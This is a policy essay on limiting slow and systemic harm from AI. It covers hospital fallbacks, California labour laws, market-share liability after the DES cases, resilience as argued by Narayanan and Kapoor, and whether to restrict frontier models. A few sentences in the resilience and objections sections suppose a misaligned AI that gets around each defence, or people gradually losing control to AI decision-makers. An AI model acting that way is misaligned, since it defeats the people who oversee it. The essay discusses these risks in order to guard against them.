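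Manual fallbacks protect against both problems if staff still know what to do. Several Californian laws may help keep such staff, although the laws are meant to protect jobs and patients. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, describes one that keeps licensed healthcare workers in charge of clinical decisions, one that stops administrators from replacing California State University faculty with AI, and one that requires public school employees to be human. But doctors who always have AI support may lose the ability to work without it, so hospitals would also need to practise, for example by running a ward without AI for a day every few months.

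The evidence for these measures comes mainly from older technology. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. A halt interrupts a chain of sales even if nobody knows which program started it. Similarly, backup power protects a hospital during a blackout even if nobody predicted the cause.

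Spare suppliers and staff cost money even in years when nothing fails. A hospital that pays for them also protects nearby hospitals, which would have to take its patients if it failed. Each hospital will therefore tend to buy too little protection unless a regulator requires it or the public pays.

### Income and political influence

MultiState reports that New Jersey legislators have proposed a tax credit of up to $750,000 for employers that adopt AI without reducing their headcount. The maximum credit is worth $15,000 per worker to a firm with 50 staff but only $150 per worker to a firm with 5,000, so it would hardly affect the largest employers. A firm could also keep its headcount steady without training anyone, by replacing everyone who leaves with an experienced worker.

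A government could instead allow the job losses and replace the income. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that people who lose jobs to AI could end up financially better off if the compensation exceeded their wages. But compensation would not restore their bargaining power, because they could no longer pressure an employer by threatening to strike and would have mainly their votes to influence the state that supports them. Davidson's proposal to give everyone money to invest would reduce this dependence on the state but not end it.

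Other measures keep people in charge of decisions. Under California's Senate Bill 947, as Xinhua reports, an employer may not let an automated system alone decide to punish or fire someone. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person has to corroborate the decision with other relevant information. Bernardi and colleagues suggest limiting automation in high-stakes roles until the systems prove trustworthy. They add that government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, such as running a company, much as competition authorities act against companies that harm consumers.

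Nobody has tested any of these policies in an economy that no longer needs most people's work, so the evidence that they would preserve people's influence in such an economy is weak. California shows that workers can still win such laws. The state's federation of labour unions sponsored Senate Bills 947 and 951, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed both because of compliance costs and possible penalties. Unions are powerful partly because employers need their members. If that need will shrink, legislators have a reason to pass such protections early.

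The federal government has mostly encouraged workers to adapt. The Labor Department's AI literacy framework sets no new rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Agency Pushes Employers to Better Train Workers on AI Use* (2026). Training may help workers compete for the jobs that remain, but it doesn't prevent job losses.

### Compensation for delayed harm

Tort law, which lets people sue for injuries, could give companies a reason to prevent slow harm by making them pay for it. But the injured person normally has to prove that a particular defendant caused the injury, which can be impossible after 20 years.

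From the 1940s until 1971, American drug companies sold a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriages. It could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it, but the cancer took at least 10 or 12 years to appear. Judith Sindell had a malignant tumour removed and sued on behalf of herself and other daughters. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and pharmacists filled prescriptions with whichever brand they had, so neither Sindell nor the companies could tell who had made her mother's pills.

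Courts already had an exception for some cases of this kind. In one, two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, and nobody could tell whose shot hit his eye. The court held both liable unless one could prove he hadn't caused the injury. But both hunters were defendants, while Sindell's appeal involved only five of the 200 companies, and the one responsible might not have been among them.

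In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court therefore created a new rule, market-share liability. If the plaintiff sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the drug, each pays a part of the damages equal to its share of the market. A company is not liable if it proves that it could not have made the pills that caused the injury. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born.

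Suppose DES did $1 million of damage to each of 1,000 women, and one company sold 20% of the DES. The company probably injured about 200 of them, so it caused about $200 million of damage. It pays nothing under the ordinary rule, because none of the women can prove whose DES harmed her. Under market-share liability, it pays $200,000 to each of the 1,000 women, including many it never harmed, and the total of $200 million roughly matches the damage it caused.

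Three of the seven judges dissented, objecting that a company might have to pay even when it was much more likely than not to have played no part in the plaintiff's injury. In the example, the chance that it played no part is 80% for each woman. The objection is correct about any single case, but the majority's rule is better at making each company pay for the harm its own product causes, which matters more if the aim is deterrence.

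### Whether the DES rule could apply to AI

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that market-share liability could apply to AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their models are similar, and some of the damage may appear only after years. The rule would also encourage companies to keep track of the products they release. Lior acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to use it for anything but the drug DES, partly because it requires interchangeable products.

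Market-share liability fits interchangeable products, such as pills with the same formula, better than it fits AI models, which can differ in how much harm they cause. Suppose two developers each have half of the market for companion chatbots, and one harms 1 in 1,000 of its users while the other harms 9 in 1,000. Each would be charged for 5 in 1,000, so the safer developer would pay five times what it should and the other would pay little more than half of what it should. Both would have less reason to improve. A court could adjust the shares for how dangerous each product was, but only if somebody had measured this at the time. The rule would fit better if dozens of companies offered the same open-weight model under their own names, though the victim might then be able to sue the model's developer.

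The DES rule also helps victims who cannot identify whose product harmed them, but many victims of AI will not have that problem. A person who talked to a chatbot for five years usually knows which one it was. It is much harder to prove that the chatbot caused their depression, which has many other possible causes. Market-share liability does not help with this, because it divides the blame only after the court has accepted that the product caused the harm.

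Of the 10,000 teenage users in the example, 600 became depressed, and 500 of them would have without the chatbot. The chatbot therefore caused 100 cases, but nobody can tell which ones. The chance that it caused any given case is one in six. Civil courts usually require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so all 600 could lose if they sued separately.

*Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) proposes class actions for harm that people can prove for a group but not for any one member. The 600 people could sue together, show that there were 100 extra cases, and share the compensation. This is easier when one algorithm treats everyone alike than when a chatbot has a different conversation with each user. Lawmakers could help by making the developer liable, since its design choices affect all users. But courts have often hesitated to rely on statistics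 in this way. The plaintiffs would also need a long-term study with a comparison group, and that monitoring has to begin years before anyone sues.

Some proposals would change the law itself. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model state bill that treats frontier models as products and allows joint and several liability for companies in their supply chain. A victim could then recover the full amount from any liable company, even if another has gone bankrupt. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence law should cover economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong.

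Neither proposal would do much about a shortage of experts, because the tools work, no firm has a duty to train people for its rivals, and those harmed include customers who were children when firms stopped hiring. Compensation law suits products that hurt people slowly, but a tax or a training subsidy is more likely to work for systemic harm without a wrongdoer.

If a harm takes 20 years to appear, the company responsible may have closed long before anyone sues, leaving nobody to pay a successful claim. Lior suggests liability insurance, which could compensate victims and reward careful companies with lower premiums. But insurers have to estimate the harm to set a price, which is difficult before much of it has appeared.

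### The general case for resilience

All four policies accept that some harm will happen and try to limit it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this should also be the main approach to catastrophic risks from AI. They call it resilience, which means acting before a shock so that it does less damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that technologies change society only as organisations learn to use them, which usually takes decades. Electricity raised productivity very little for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. If AI spreads in the same way, people will have time to notice problems and adapt. They support this argument with an estimate that generative AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of American work hours in August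 2024.

More recent surveys, including The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, allow a check.

| United States | 2024 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 45% | 62% |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 33% | 45% |
| Work hours assisted by it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saves | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts AI adoption at about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But the St. Louis Fed found that more than half of workers use AI in fewer than 3% of the tasks it studied, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that only a quarter of users use it every day.

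AI-assisted work hours have been growing by a little over a quarter each year. If that continued, AI would assist half of all work hours by about 2035. This is much faster than the spread of electricity but much slower than the growth in accounts and apps suggests, so the evidence so far fits the premise of slow diffusion fairly well. However, the surveys ask workers about their own hours, so they may miss jobs that an AI agent does from start to finish. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, similarly objects that the essay's measure leaves out the use of AI through companies' own software.

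Slow diffusion is also less reassuring than it sounds. Firms can cut junior hiring because of what they expect AI to do, well before it assists many hours of work. People could also lose influence gradually, over decades. And criminals can use a model to attack a factory without the reorganisation the factory would need to adopt AI itself. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this point about criminals in a May 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

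Bernardi and colleagues offer a more practical way to plan. They take AI systems' abilities and availability as given and look for places to intervene afterwards, in cases such as a criminal using AI to write emails that trick a weapons manufacturer's staff into giving access to secret designs.

- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive, for example by hiding staff contact details or punishing offenders.
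- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example by training staff and letting very few people open the designs.
- Remedy reduces the damage after a success, for example by keeping false designs among the real ones.

These effects multiply, so no single measure has to be very effective. If avoidance prevents half of the attempts, defence stops 80% of the rest, and remedies halve the damage from those that succeed, only 5% of the original damage remains (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5). All three measures work whichever model the criminal uses.

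Slow harm is harder to remedy. If people gradually lose control to AI decision-makers, Bernardi and colleagues suggest taking power away from the harmful systems. This remedy requires people who still have the power to do so, so policy for this risk has to rely mainly on avoidance and defence.

### Objections and replies

Resilience may be useless against a sudden, permanent catastrophe, because no compensation scheme or repair plan helps people who have died in an engineered pandemic. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that society may adapt too slowly if some damage becomes irreversible while a danger goes unchecked.

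Resilience also includes measures that work before harm occurs. In biology, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try to get around these controls. These measures would protect against terrorists whether they used a textbook or AI. The case for relying on resilience is weaker if the adversary is a highly capable AI system that can find its way around each defence. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, but anyone who disagrees has good reason to want limits on the models as well.

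Critics can also object that no one is clearly responsible for a policy that involves the whole of society. A law on frontier models affects a few companies, and one agency can enforce it. Better security for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses needs legislation, money and cooperation between many bodies. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, and think this is why the American government has done so little. They reply that the government has to get better at ordinary policymaking anyway, because restrictions on models will not hold for long. That may be true, but a plan that depends on a much more competent government needs some account of what happens without one. Dividing the work helps, because a bank regulator, for example, can test banks' dependence on AI suppliers without waiting for a national strategy.

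A third problem is that people can use the word "systemic" to justify almost any policy. Nearly everything affects the labour market or public trust, so people can relabel a policy they already wanted as protection from AI. Even Narayanan and Kapoor's list of measures worth taking in any future includes protecting the free press and fair labour markets, which could cover a wide range of policies. They do say that governments should avoid restricting people's freedom on grounds that others can reasonably reject.

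Legislators could apply a stricter test by asking what mechanism a policy interrupts, what measurement would show whether it is working, and when it will expire unless they renew it. A requirement for hospitals to practise working without AI would pass easily, but a general ban on automating office work would have more difficulty because it is hard to name a measurement that could show it was failing.

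### Measures that suit both views, and real conflicts

Many measures are worth taking whichever kind of hazard matters more. A power company that can restart its grid by hand is safer from both a criminal with a powerful model and a faulty update. Incident reporting, whistleblower protection, outside testing and more technical experts in government help with dangerous models and also reveal problems that build slowly. The steps that the EU's Code requires of developers would be more useful if hospitals and employers had to report what happened after they adopted the models. *Radical Optionality* similarly argues for keeping options open while AI's future capabilities are uncertain, and for building up the government's ability to respond. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology*, which rejects most of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, accepts that their policy conclusions may be right.

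Other measures help with one kind of hazard and worsen the other. Slower adoption gives researchers a comparison group and keeps people in practice, but a hospital that adopts AI slowly may also be slow to use it to find its own security flaws, and attackers will not delay their own use of it.

The sharpest conflict is over whether to restrict frontier models to a few firms. A regulator can inspect five developers far more easily than 500, and a dangerous model is harder to steal if fewer companies hold it. But every bank and hospital would then depend on those five developers. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when one flaw exposed a large share of the world's computers. Restriction would also mean that fewer outside researchers could study the models closely, and it would give a handful of owners much of the power that worries proponents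 of the gradual disempowerment argument. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer wide access and more competition, though they concede that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

They doubt that compromise will work here, but a temporary restriction could serve both aims. They estimate that models anyone can use are at most a few months behind the best. If a new model can break into well-defended networks, its developer could give it first to the people who defend hospitals and power grids, and they could use those months to fix the vulnerabilities it finds. Anyone who proposed to restrict it for longer would have to show that the extra safety outweighed the dependence on a few suppliers.

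When an ability is new and dangerous, it makes sense to start with a restriction, because governments can lift one later but nobody can recall an open-weight model. But the firms that benefit from the restriction will have the money and the motive to keep it in place. If it ends on a fixed date unless legislators vote to extend it, those firms have to persuade legislators to keep it.
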